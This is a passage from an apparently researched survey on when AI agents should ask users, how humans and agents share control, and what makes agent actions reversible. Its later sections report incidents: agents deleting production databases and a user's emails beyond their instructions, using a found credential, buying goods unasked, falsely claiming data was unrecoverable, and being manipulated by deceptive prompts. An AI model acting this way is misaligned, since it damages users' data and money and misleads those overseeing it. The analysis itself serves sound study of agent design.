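In both columns, the flight the user names is more likely to be the right one. The agent therefore follows the answer and is right with probability 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.9. The expected value is 9, so the answer adds 2. The agent should ask if the interruption subtracts 1 but not if it subtracts 2.5.

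Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for an agent to ask its user. Scerri and colleagues describe an earlier approach in which an agent gave up control whenever its uncertainty was high. Such an agent would ask its user to choose between two identical seats, although neither choice could improve the trip. But an agent that is 99 per cent sure and has 1,000 at stake would gain 10 on average from an answer that is sure to be right.

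### Answers that the agent would ignore

Now suppose the agent is already 95 per cent sure that the user prefers the morning, and the answer is still 90 per cent reliable. The user answers "evening" by mistake with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and correctly with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Even after the user answers "evening", the morning flight is about twice as likely to be the right one. The agent would book it whatever the user said, so asking has no value.

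By the agent's calculation, asking would do harm if the user's choice were binding. The agent would be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 95, so the expected value would fall from 9.5 to 9. If the user's button press were only advice, it would not change the expected value.

Treating a stated preference only as evidence has a rationale, since a traveller who presses "evening" because she has confused two dates does not want the evening flight. But the calculation depends on whether the agent's confidence is justified. If agents that report 95 per cent confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time, ignoring the user yields 8 and following her yields 9. Mirsky and colleagues cite research on metacognition that distinguishes how confident people say they are from how well they can tell their correct judgements from their incorrect ones. They see recognising when an agent's reading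 of a person is too unreliable to act on as an open challenge for agents.

The calculation also assumes that the user already had a preference and that the answer only reports it. But people often form a preference while answering, and they may value having made the choice. In those cases, the answer partly determines which flight is right. A user's answer doesn't determine facts in this way, so if the user and the airport disagree about whether the airport is open, the agent should believe the airport.

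A better response to a surprising preference is to check it, for example by telling the user that the evening flight lands after midnight and asking again. If she repeats her answer, and errors in the two answers are independent, the evening flight is 81 per cent likely to be right, and the agent should book it. This plan succeeds 98.1 per cent of the time, so it is worth 9.81, compared with 9.5 for acting at once. The first question gains nothing on its own, but it gains 0.31 if the agent can follow it up, which is necessary only 14 per cent of the time.

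The second question has to include new information, such as the arrival time, or the user may repeat the mistake. Since the agent can check this way, it has little excuse for overruling a clear preference about the user's own trip. If her answer seems unlikely, the agent has good reason to confirm it, but not to book the other flight without telling her.

### Thresholds for asking, acting and doing nothing

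Sometimes the agent has to estimate whether the user wants help at all. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, studied this problem with LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. Its developers initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

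LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or go ahead and fill in an appointment for the user to edit. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. With invented values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, the choice might look like this:

| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
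| Act | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected values are

Do nothing: 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Ask: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p

Act: 1.0p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good at p = 0.3, and asking and acting are equally good at p = 0.8. The agent should do nothing below 0.3, ask between 0.3 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. Once a designer has worked out the two thresholds, the agent only has to compare its estimate of p with them.

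The thresholds depend on the situation. Unwanted questions and unwanted actions are both worse when the user is concentrating on something else. Subtracting 0.2 from the value of each raises the lower threshold to about 0.42 and leaves the upper one at 0.8, so the agent asks less often. If an unwanted question is as annoying as an unwanted appointment, the agent should never ask.

LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. The system also waited before offering help, and it waited longer after long messages, because a study of several users had found that people spent more time on these before turning to the calendar. If the user ignored a question, the animated character asking it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Treating silence as a no was sensible because the user could still start the service with one click, whereas if Friday stayed silent, colleagues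 could end up waiting in a meeting room.

Horvitz assigns a value directly to asking the user, without modeling the chance that the answer is wrong. His thresholds suit a question like "Shall I open your calendar?", because people rarely answer it wrongly and can easily correct a mistake. The thresholds need more detail when the user's answer is doubtful. The paper explains the design clearly but reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut.

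### Collaborative control

Robot researchers applied a similar idea to questions about the world. In 1999, Terrence Fong and Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University and Charles Baur of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne proposed collaborative control for remotely driven vehicles. The person sets the overall goals, and the robot does the driving instead of waiting for commands as in ordinary remote driving. The robot asks the person questions as it might ask an expert.

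A robot that cannot tell whether a shape ahead is a rock or a shadow can send the operator a picture and ask. It weighs the reply together with its own sensor readings. It changes course if the reply seems useful, and relies on its own plan if the reply seems harmful or never arrives. The robot therefore has to be able to look after itself while it waits. Its designers have to decide in advance what it can ask, and they can vary the number and detail of the questions with the operator's expertise.

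Treating answers as a resource makes sense here because the operator and the robot are both estimating the same fact, and an operator with a poor picture or a slow connection may well be wrong. Other researchers later extended the approach to several sources of control and found that the system still performed well when a sizeable fraction of those sources malfunctioned. The robot has much less reason to discount an answer when it asks where the operator wants to go.

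The approach also lets one person assist several robots, since each needs attention only when it asks a question. But a complicated task can produce many questions, and the operator has to understand each robot's situation before answering.

### When computer-using agents should pause

Agents that operate websites face the same choice at almost every step. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first studied what happens when such an agent does not ask. Four blind or low-vision people used an agent for a week and gave it 576 feasible tasks. The agent reported finishing 484, but only 189 were right. In 182 of the others, the user had left out a necessary detail or several options fitted the request. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. Interviews about a sample of the tasks showed that, in 95 per cent of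 such situations, participants had not realised they had a choice.

Morae pauses for these choices. At each step, it first completes any action that the user needs in order to choose well, such as sorting the products by price. It then generates questions, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the page and its record of earlier steps. If it finds an ambiguity and has enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, it stops and shows the options. If it lacks the detail, it gathers more before asking. If it finds no ambiguity that matters, it carries on.

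Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. They ran each task three times. A run succeeded if the agent paused at exactly the right step, or completed a task that needed no pause.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was necessary | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was necessary | 44.8% | 55.5% |
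| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |

Morae's small overall lead depends on the mix of tasks. At these success rates, Morae would fall behind Operator if fewer than about 42 per cent of tasks needed a pause. In the field study, annotators found ambiguity in 32 per cent of feasible tasks, although they looked for it only where the agent had wrongly reported success. However, unnecessary and missed questions count equally in the test. If a wrong purchase is much worse for the user than a short interruption, Morae's extra questions could still be worthwhile.

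Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the open-source agent that Morae extends. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks and made 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with 3.9 and 3.0 with Operator. Tasks took 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator. The pauses probably helped, but the study does not isolate their effect, because Morae also gave audio feedback and worked with participants' screen readers, while Operator showed its browser as a stream of images.

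Some participants wanted to choose how often the agent would interrupt them. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, with a threshold fitted to the user and the task. This would bring Morae closer to Horvitz's design.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that handles clarifying questions and approvals separately. A coordinating agent can ask the user to clarify a task before it proposes a plan. During the work, it is instructed to ask for help only after the other agents have tried. For approvals, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always requests approval for the first type, such as uploading a file, and never for the last, such as scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask.

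Mozannar and colleagues tested the questions on 162 tasks with a language model playing the user. The system completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. With this user, it asked for help during the work in only 10 per cent of tasks, so these questions cannot explain the whole gain of 21.6 percentage points. The simulated user also commented on the plans beforehand and, in 18 per cent of tasks, supplied the final answer when the system had failed to produce one. The result shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but not how much of the gain came from well-timed questions.

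The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had used Magentic-UI for about an hour. Six found it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart, while five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One wanted the agent to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. Two preferred to answer several questions at once. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just approve or reject an action. A system can evidently require too many approvals and ask too few questions, and a single setting for how often it interrupts would not fix both.

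More involvement can also make the result worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people do six simulated tasks with an agent, including currency exchange, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

| Participants could | Average plan quality (out of 5) | Correct results |
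|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Correct the steps | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Do both | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not statistically significant overall, but they were clearer in particular tasks. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was already perfect, and success fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent when participants could edit it. Its plan for exchanging currency always failed, and edits raised success from zero to 10–13 per cent. When planning the trip, the agent often chose the wrong itinerary despite a good plan, and correcting its steps raised success from about 5 per cent to over 20 per cent.

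This is much what we would expect from the flight example when the user's answer is binding. The user's input helps when the agent is probably wrong and does harm when the agent is more reliable than the user. Participants were also poor at telling these cases apart. Of those who could not edit the failing currency plan, between 80 and 89 per cent trusted it. Being involved increased their workload too. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and comparatively weak model, so its success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but plausible mistakes will probably remain hard to spot.

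Participants who could correct the steps could either advise the agent, by writing feedback and letting it try again, or make a binding correction, by choosing the action from a list and filling in the details. They gave feedback 254 times and specified the action 445 times, even though specifying it was more work. He and colleagues do not report why, but feedback left the agent free to make another mistake.

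## Deciding and acting jointly

The outcome of a joint action depends on what both the user and the agent do at the time. Two people carrying a table act jointly, because the table changes course if either of them turns. Two drivers who swap places every hour take turns, because only one of them is in charge at any moment. The parties to a transfer-of-control strategy also take turns in this way. If the user picks the date of a trip and the agent picks the hotel, they have divided the work.

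*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) covers both joint and divided work with robots. In one experiment, the user and the software moved the same robot arm to pick up a bite of food. In another, the user wrapped one box while the robot stamped a different one. They had to keep out of each other's way, but each decided its own movements.

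A joint action needs a rule for combining what the two parties want. The system can average their commands, count votes, or give them time to settle a disagreement.

### Blending commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat a robot's assistance to a remote operator as a weighted average. Their earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), gives the formula:

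executed command = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's command, P is the command the robot predicts will serve the user's aim, and α is the weight given to P, between 0 and 1. If a wheelchair user steers 20 degrees left, the chair's software proposes 10 degrees left, and α is 0.4, the chair turns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 degrees left. Taking turns is the special case in which α is always either 0 or 1.

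Averaging can turn two good commands into a bad one. Suppose a post is straight ahead, and the user steers 30 degrees left of it while the software steers 30 degrees right. With equal weights, the wheelchair goes straight into the post.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help much, because one party has to have nearly all the control for the chair to avoid the post. If the chair hits the post at any angle within 20 degrees of straight ahead, the blended angle of −30 + 60α is safe only when α is below 1/6 or above 5/6.

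Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the fault to a hidden assumption that each party has one best course and that other courses get steadily worse the further they are from it. He uses this assumption to derive the weighted average from a more general probabilistic model. A post in the way breaks the assumption because it leaves two good courses with a terrible one between them.

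Trautman instead proposes that the software keep several routes open until it has considered the user's command. For example, if the software scores left at 0.45, right at 0.55 and straight ahead at 0, and the user's command fits these routes with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, multiplying the scores gives 0.36 for left, 0.055 for right and 0 for straight ahead. The chair therefore goes left.

### Inferring the user's goal

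Dragan and Srinivasa's robot infers the user's goal, then works out its own command. If the chair's software infers that the user is heading for a door on the left, it also steers left, and the average of the two commands is safe. If the door is directly behind the post, the software must predict the user's route as well as the destination.

One way to infer the goal is to ask how far out of the way the user has gone if a given object is the target. Suppose an operator has moved a robot's hand 4 units. Object A was 5 units from the start and is now 3 away, so going there by this route takes 7 units, a detour of 2. Object B was 9 units from the start and is now 5.5 away, a detour of only 0.5. If the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the detour, and both objects were equally likely at first, B's probability is

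e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2)) = 0.82

A simpler rule that always picks the nearest object would wrongly pick A.

The robot can then give itself more weight as its confidence grows. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid robot, which never took full charge, with an aggressive one, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used their own body movements to guide a robot arm towards one of two objects. When the robot predicted the right object and the task was hard, every student was faster with the aggressive version. When it predicted the wrong object, the timid version was faster. From these times, the researchers estimated that the aggressive robot would be faster overall only if it were wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases.

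Eight students are too few to make that figure a design rule. In their comments, some preferred the timid robot on easy tasks, even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. A user can therefore be satisfied with an action even when they no longer share control of it.

Waiting for confidence also delays help. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, a robot that waited until the goal was fairly certain assisted only 31 per cent of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to start. Their system estimates the remaining cost of each movement for every possible goal, weights the costs by the goals' probabilities and chooses the movement with the lowest average. It can lower and turn the fork before it is clear which bite the user wants, because those movements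 help with every bite.

Users reached their goals faster and used the joystick less with this system than with Dragan and Srinivasa's method. They preferred it for feeding, but showed no clear preference in a simpler grasping task. The system also avoids the problem with the post, because it accounts for the user's command before evaluating its own action. A straight course would score badly whichever goal the user had.

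Goal inference should be especially useful when the user's commands are unreliable. In *Brain–Computer Interface Control with Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025), Lee, Kao and colleagues tested this with four people, one of whom was paralysed. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a program translated it into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. An AI copilot helped steer the cursor or arm towards the likely target.

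With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the unaided rate. A second copilot let the same participant move blocks around a table with the robot arm, which had been impossible without help. These gains are large, but they come from one participant and from tasks with only a few possible targets. The user's goal would be much harder to infer in a cluttered kitchen.

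### Blending with current robot models

Linear blending remains one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Control barrier functions are mathematical constraints that keep a robot within a safe region, so they can stop a blended command from causing a collision. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) applies them to a walking robot. The software's weight was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators used the joystick for 42 per cent of the trial, compared with 88 per cent when they controlled the robot alone.

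Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They compared three rules that apply whenever the person gives a command. Under equal blending, α is 0.5. Under takeover, it is 0. The third rule sets α by how closely the two movements agree in direction:

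α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between them. The model has almost complete control when the movements point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposed. When the person does nothing, the model controls the robot under all three rules.

The researchers chose ten simulated tasks in which they had moved the objects or changed the instruction, because the model performs poorly after such changes.

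| Who controlled the robot | Success | Human intervention | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.0% | 0% | 30.7 s |
| Equal blending | 92.6% | 10.8% | 11.1 s |
| Takeover | 93.2% | 11.7% | 13.2 s |
| Weighting by agreement | 97.4% | 30.0% | 13.0 s |
| Person alone | 98.8% | 100% | 46.0 s |

With brief human help, a model that usually failed on its own could succeed. Takeover, in which the person and the model never act at the same time, succeeded as often as equal blending, with about the same amount of intervention. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a person available to correct the model, and averaging added little except some speed. Weighting by agreement succeeded most often of the three methods, but people intervened almost three times as much.

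Joint control can do better than either the person or the model alone, even when the model is good. In another set of simulated tasks, the model alone completed 91.3 per cent of the subtasks it attempted, and a person with triple the usual time completed 86.8 per cent. Together they completed 94.9 per cent using the agreement rule.

Under the agreement rule, the robot would avoid the post but pass it on the right, although the user chose the left. The user's and the software's movements are 30 degrees to either side of the post, so they are 60 degrees apart. The formula treats this as strong agreement and gives the software 95 per cent of the control.

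Some commands can't be usefully averaged, such as whether a robot's gripper opens or closes. Zhou and colleagues let either the user or the model close it. Under their formula, the user can't drop an object while the model is commanding the gripper to hold on, even during a takeover.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a robot that can move only along a grid, where the user commands "up" and the software commands "right". The paper blends the probabilities of the two commands, so with weights of 0.6 for the user and 0.4 for the software, the robot goes up 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent. This may be acceptable for small, repeated movements, but few people would want an agent to choose their hotel at random.

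### Voting

Voting is another way to choose between distinct options. Around 2000, Suzanne Barber and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin developed Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy, a framework in which agents allocate votes among themselves for each goal. An agent's votes are supposed to represent its degree of autonomy over the goal. An agent with all the votes decides alone, and an agent with none follows the others' decisions. Agents can change the allocation as circumstances change.

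A party's share of the votes can be very different from its influence. Suppose a user and a planning agent have 2 votes each and a checking agent has 1. A majority is 3, so any two of them can win together and none can win alone. The checking agent has half as many votes as the user but the same influence, because each party's vote changes the result only when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote.

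The number of votes needed to win matters as much as the allocation:

| Votes needed, with weights 2, 2 and 1 | Who can win | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any two parties | All three have equal influence |
| 4 | The user and the planning agent together | The checking agent's vote never matters |
| 5 | Only all three together | Everyone has a veto |

This calculation treats the voters as independent. If the two agents run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes and usually vote the same way, so their 3 votes would defeat the user's 2. If the user had 3 votes out of 6 and a majority required 4, the user could block any proposal but would need one agent's support to pass it. With 4 votes out of 7, the user would decide alone.

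Voting is even less useful for one user and one agent. If the user has 60 votes and the agent has 40, the user wins every disagreement under majority rule. If the rule requires both to agree, each has a veto. No allocation of votes gives the agent 40 per cent of the influence, but blending or a lottery can.

### Resolving disagreement before a deadline

Nathan Schurr, Janusz Marecki and Milind Tambe studied disagreement between humans and agents after a firefighting simulation in which a human commander's input sometimes made a team of software agents controlling fire engines perform worse. The commander had a better view of the whole disaster but could not keep up with the situation around each engine, so the team should neither accept all of the commander's decisions nor reject them all.

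Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, extend the earlier work on transfers of control, which had treated a person's decision as final. Their model has seven states for each team decision:

- The agents have control, or the human does.
- The agents have decided, and the human either agrees or disagrees.
- The human has decided, and the agents either accept the decision or believe it will substantially reduce the team's reward.
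- The task is finished.

In the first two states, the party in control can decide or transfer control. Once one party has decided, the team can carry out the decision or, if the other party disputes it, try to resolve the disagreement. Time is continuous in the model, and each action's duration follows a probability distribution. The team gets no reward if it finishes after the deadline.

Whether to resolve a dispute depends mainly on the time left. For example, a disputed decision might save 5 buildings and an agreed one 8, while a discussion that misses the deadline would save none. The discussion is then worthwhile only if its chance of ending in time is above 5/8. If the chance is one half, the discussion would save 4 buildings on average, so the team should carry out the disputed decision.

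In one of the researchers' test cases, resolving a dispute took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. When the human disputed the agents' decision, the best policy was to start resolving the dispute only if at least 14.8 seconds remained before the deadline. If nobody had decided yet, the best policy was for the human to keep control until 3.6 seconds before the deadline and then hand the decision to the faster agents.

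In the 2008 version, the team cannot break off a discussion. A fuller version, *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains* (2009), lets the team interrupt it at any moment. In the example, the team could talk until just before the deadline and fall back on the disputed decision if there is still no agreement. If the chance of agreement is one half, this is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 buildings, which is better than acting at once. The team should stop talking when the growing risk of missing the deadline outweighs the chance that a little more discussion will bring agreement.

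Schurr and colleagues tested the 2008 version in the fire simulation with six agents, 8.7 seconds to the deadline, and disputes that were useful half the time. Over 50 runs, the team saved more buildings on average with their policy than by always accepting or always rejecting the disputed human decision. The advantage shrank as disputes took longer to resolve, but it was statistically significant even at its smallest.

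The human in these tests was also simulated, which made repeated runs possible but left out how a real commander might react to an objection from software. The model treats resolving a dispute as an action that takes an uncertain amount of time and leads to a better result, but it does not specify how the parties should do it. A designer still needs a way to persuade the party that is wrong. Without one, an agent that refuses to yield could win most disputes by holding out until time runs out.

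### Shared workspaces and takeover

In current software agents, joint work often takes place in a shared document or browser. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a system for researchers in which the user and the agent write a plan together, then divide most of the work by assigning each step to one or the other. They can revise the plan after carrying out part of it. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa made the agent easier to steer and no harder to use. Seven researchers also used it for a week on their own projects.

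*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to joint action, because the person and the agent can both act in the workspace without waiting for a turn. Its tasks are planning trips, analysing tables of data and writing surveys of related research. Real users preferred the collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related research.

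Those figures cover only tasks that the teams completed, so they overstate the advantage if collaboration also caused some teams to fail. Shao and colleagues found that agents still had trouble communicating, keeping track of the situation and balancing their own initiative with the user's control.

A shared workspace also needs a way for the user to step in. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption from takeover. Users interrupt an agent by pausing or stopping it, and take over by doing its work directly, such as by controlling its browser or completing a step in its plan.

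Taking over from an agent or stopping it is simple between steps and difficult in the middle of one. If an agent has pressed "Pay" for a hotel room and the user takes over before the confirmation appears, the user may not know whether the payment went through, and pressing the button again could buy a second room. If an agent is renaming 200 files and the user stops it after 120, the folder contains two naming schemes and fits neither the agent's plan nor the user's.

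When a user interrupts an agent, it can stop at once, which may leave work half-finished, or finish the current step, which may be what the user wanted to prevent. The better choice depends on the step. The agent should probably finish saving a file but stop before sending the next email in a batch. Smaller steps make the choice easier, since the agent can reach a safe stopping point sooner.

The user also needs to know what the agent has done, what is still running and what it was about to do. In their framework of autonomy levels, Feng and colleagues list as an open question how agents that work alongside their users should respond to a takeover request. Such agents can continue long tasks while the user does something else, so the user may take over a task without seeing how it reached its current state.

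## What makes an agent's decision reversible

A user who stops an agent or takes over from it still has to deal with whatever it has already done. People call almost any remedy "undoing" the action, but remedies differ in what they leave changed.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's web agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card, instead of listing options. He might have tried to undo this in five ways, depending on when he noticed.

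| Remedy | In this case | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling before effect | He stops the agent before it submits the order | Only the time spent |
| Overriding | He switches to cheaper eggs while the shop is filling the order | His choice replaces the agent's, but he still has an order |
| Restoring the earlier state | The shop takes the eggs back and refunds everything | The driver's trip and the record of the order |
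| Compensating | He keeps the eggs and gets a credit for his trouble | The purchase, plus the credit |
| Revoking authority | He removes his card from the agent's account | The purchase, the charge and the delivery |

Strictly speaking, only restoring the earlier state reverses a decision. Cancelling and overriding work only before the agent's decision has taken full effect. Revoking the agent's authority doesn't stop the delivery of eggs it has already ordered, but revocation is easy to mistake for a reversal because it feels decisive.

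Restoring an earlier state can also remove too much. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 5 bookings from a database of 100, and customers make 20 new ones before anyone notices. Restoring the copy from before the deletion would recover the 5 but lose the 20. The user wants all 120, which is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. To get there, somebody has to put back only the 5 deleted bookings.

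### Five conditions for a reversal

A user can reverse an agent's action only if all of these are true:

- The earlier state survives, or somebody has the means to rebuild it.
- The user learns of the action.
- The user can reach the control that reverses it.
- The reversal window, the time during which someone can still undo the decision at acceptable cost, is open.
- The effects have not passed to people whose position nobody can restore.

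A deletion by an agent can be undone only if the deleted data can be recovered or a copy survives. In November 2025, a photographer in Greece was using Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, to build a program for sorting photos. He had chosen a mode that lets the agent run commands without his approval. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), a command meant to clear the project's temporary files deleted everything on his D: drive. He knew about the deletion, had full control of his computer, and owned the files, but the command had bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover them. He had copies of most of the files on another drive, but lost the rest.

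To reverse an agent's decision, a user has to know about it. If an agent moves an important email to the trash, the user can restore it with one click, but will only look for it if they know it is missing. Users also have to know about a pending action to cancel it. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. The instructions waited in a queue, but nobody saw them until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

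**Access to the control.** PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. In the first account of the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with the database. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

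In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite backups in case of disaster, and that these survived the deletion but looked unavailable to the customer. Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, about three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). At first, Crane knew what had happened and the data still existed, but only Railway's staff had the access needed to restore it.

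Users can also lose access to the control that stops an agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to save space and lost her instruction to wait. According to her posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

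**Time.** Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but no time to undo one made through its API, the interface for software. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how another customer used the API to delete the wrong volume while fixing a fault, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A member of staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

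Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to its API as well. Even so, a window that opens at 6 p.m. on a Friday closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Gmail allows more time. According to Google, a deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days, and administrators of organisational accounts then have another 25 days to restore it. On day 40, an administrator of such an account can still restore the message, but the user can't, even if they know exactly what it said.

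An agent's action can be hard to undo when it affects other people. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, it replied that it could not restore the member's place. Adding a name to a list is easy, but a place in a queue depends on who else is in it. If someone further down has already taken the free spot in the class, giving it to the removed member means taking it from that person. The gym's staff may have been able to restore the member's place even though the agent could not.

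A reversal needs all five conditions, so it can fail often even when each condition is usually met. If each one holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 per cent of the time. In practice the conditions are linked, because a delay caused by one gives the others time to fail. Crane could not reach the surviving copy on Friday, and by Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars that his customers had no records of.

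### Mistaken claims about recovery

Users also need to know whether a reversal is possible, and they can't rely on agents or companies to tell them. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. According to The Register, "the platform" (in context, probably the agent) also wrongly claimed that it could not restore the database. The customer restored it with a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version.

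A false "no" may lead the user to stop looking while reversal is still possible, or to start time-consuming repairs. Before Railway found the data, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was also still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. He expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

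A false "yes" is more dangerous because it can lead an agent to act. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the command certainly affected more than the task required.

Railway's staff may also have been wrong when they told antjanlaban that the data was gone for good. The company later recovered PocketOS's data after the same command. Nobody in the forum thread mentions searching the offsite backups, so a copy of antjanlaban's data may have existed too.

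One successful recovery doesn't reliably predict another. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked Railway to look for a copy, as it had done for PocketOS. The customer was told that the cases were very different because Railway has safeguards for the deletion of a whole volume.

In the OpenClaw incident, Yue clearly lost control of the agent, but she could probably have recovered her emails unless it also emptied the trash. The agent's message, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived emails are not deleted, and those in Gmail's trash normally stay there for 30 days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.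 Other reports make the damage sound more permanent than this evidence supports. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, and Wang and colleagues write that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

### Disclosed secrets

Restoring files cannot take back information that an agent has already sent to someone. Wang and colleagues describe a financial services firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. A checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the earlier state, would have been useless because the firm still had all its records, and restoring them would not have removed the copy that somebody else now held.

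When an agent reveals a secret, how much the user can repair depends partly on the kind of secret. If it is a password, the user can change it, and the old one becomes useless. This only compensates for the leak, but it works almost as well as reversing it if nobody has used the password in the meantime. A user cannot change their date of birth or medical history.

Whether a disclosure can be reversed also depends on who received the information. In an older case, an Amazon Alexa device recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple could ask him to delete the recording, but he would still know what they had said.

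Copies are harder to control when many people can reach them. Microsoft Copilot kept returning content, including keys and access tokens, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because those changes did not remove the stored copies.

An agent that can read files but not change them may seem safer than it is. If it can also send messages or open web addresses, it can disclose what it reads.

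### Degree, cost and time

Most actions are neither perfectly reversible nor completely irreversible. Suppose a user discovers a mistake at time t. Let C(t) be the cost of reversing it, R(t) the loss that would remain afterwards, and F(t) the further loss from leaving the decision in place. Reversing it is worthwhile if

C(t) + R(t) < F(t)

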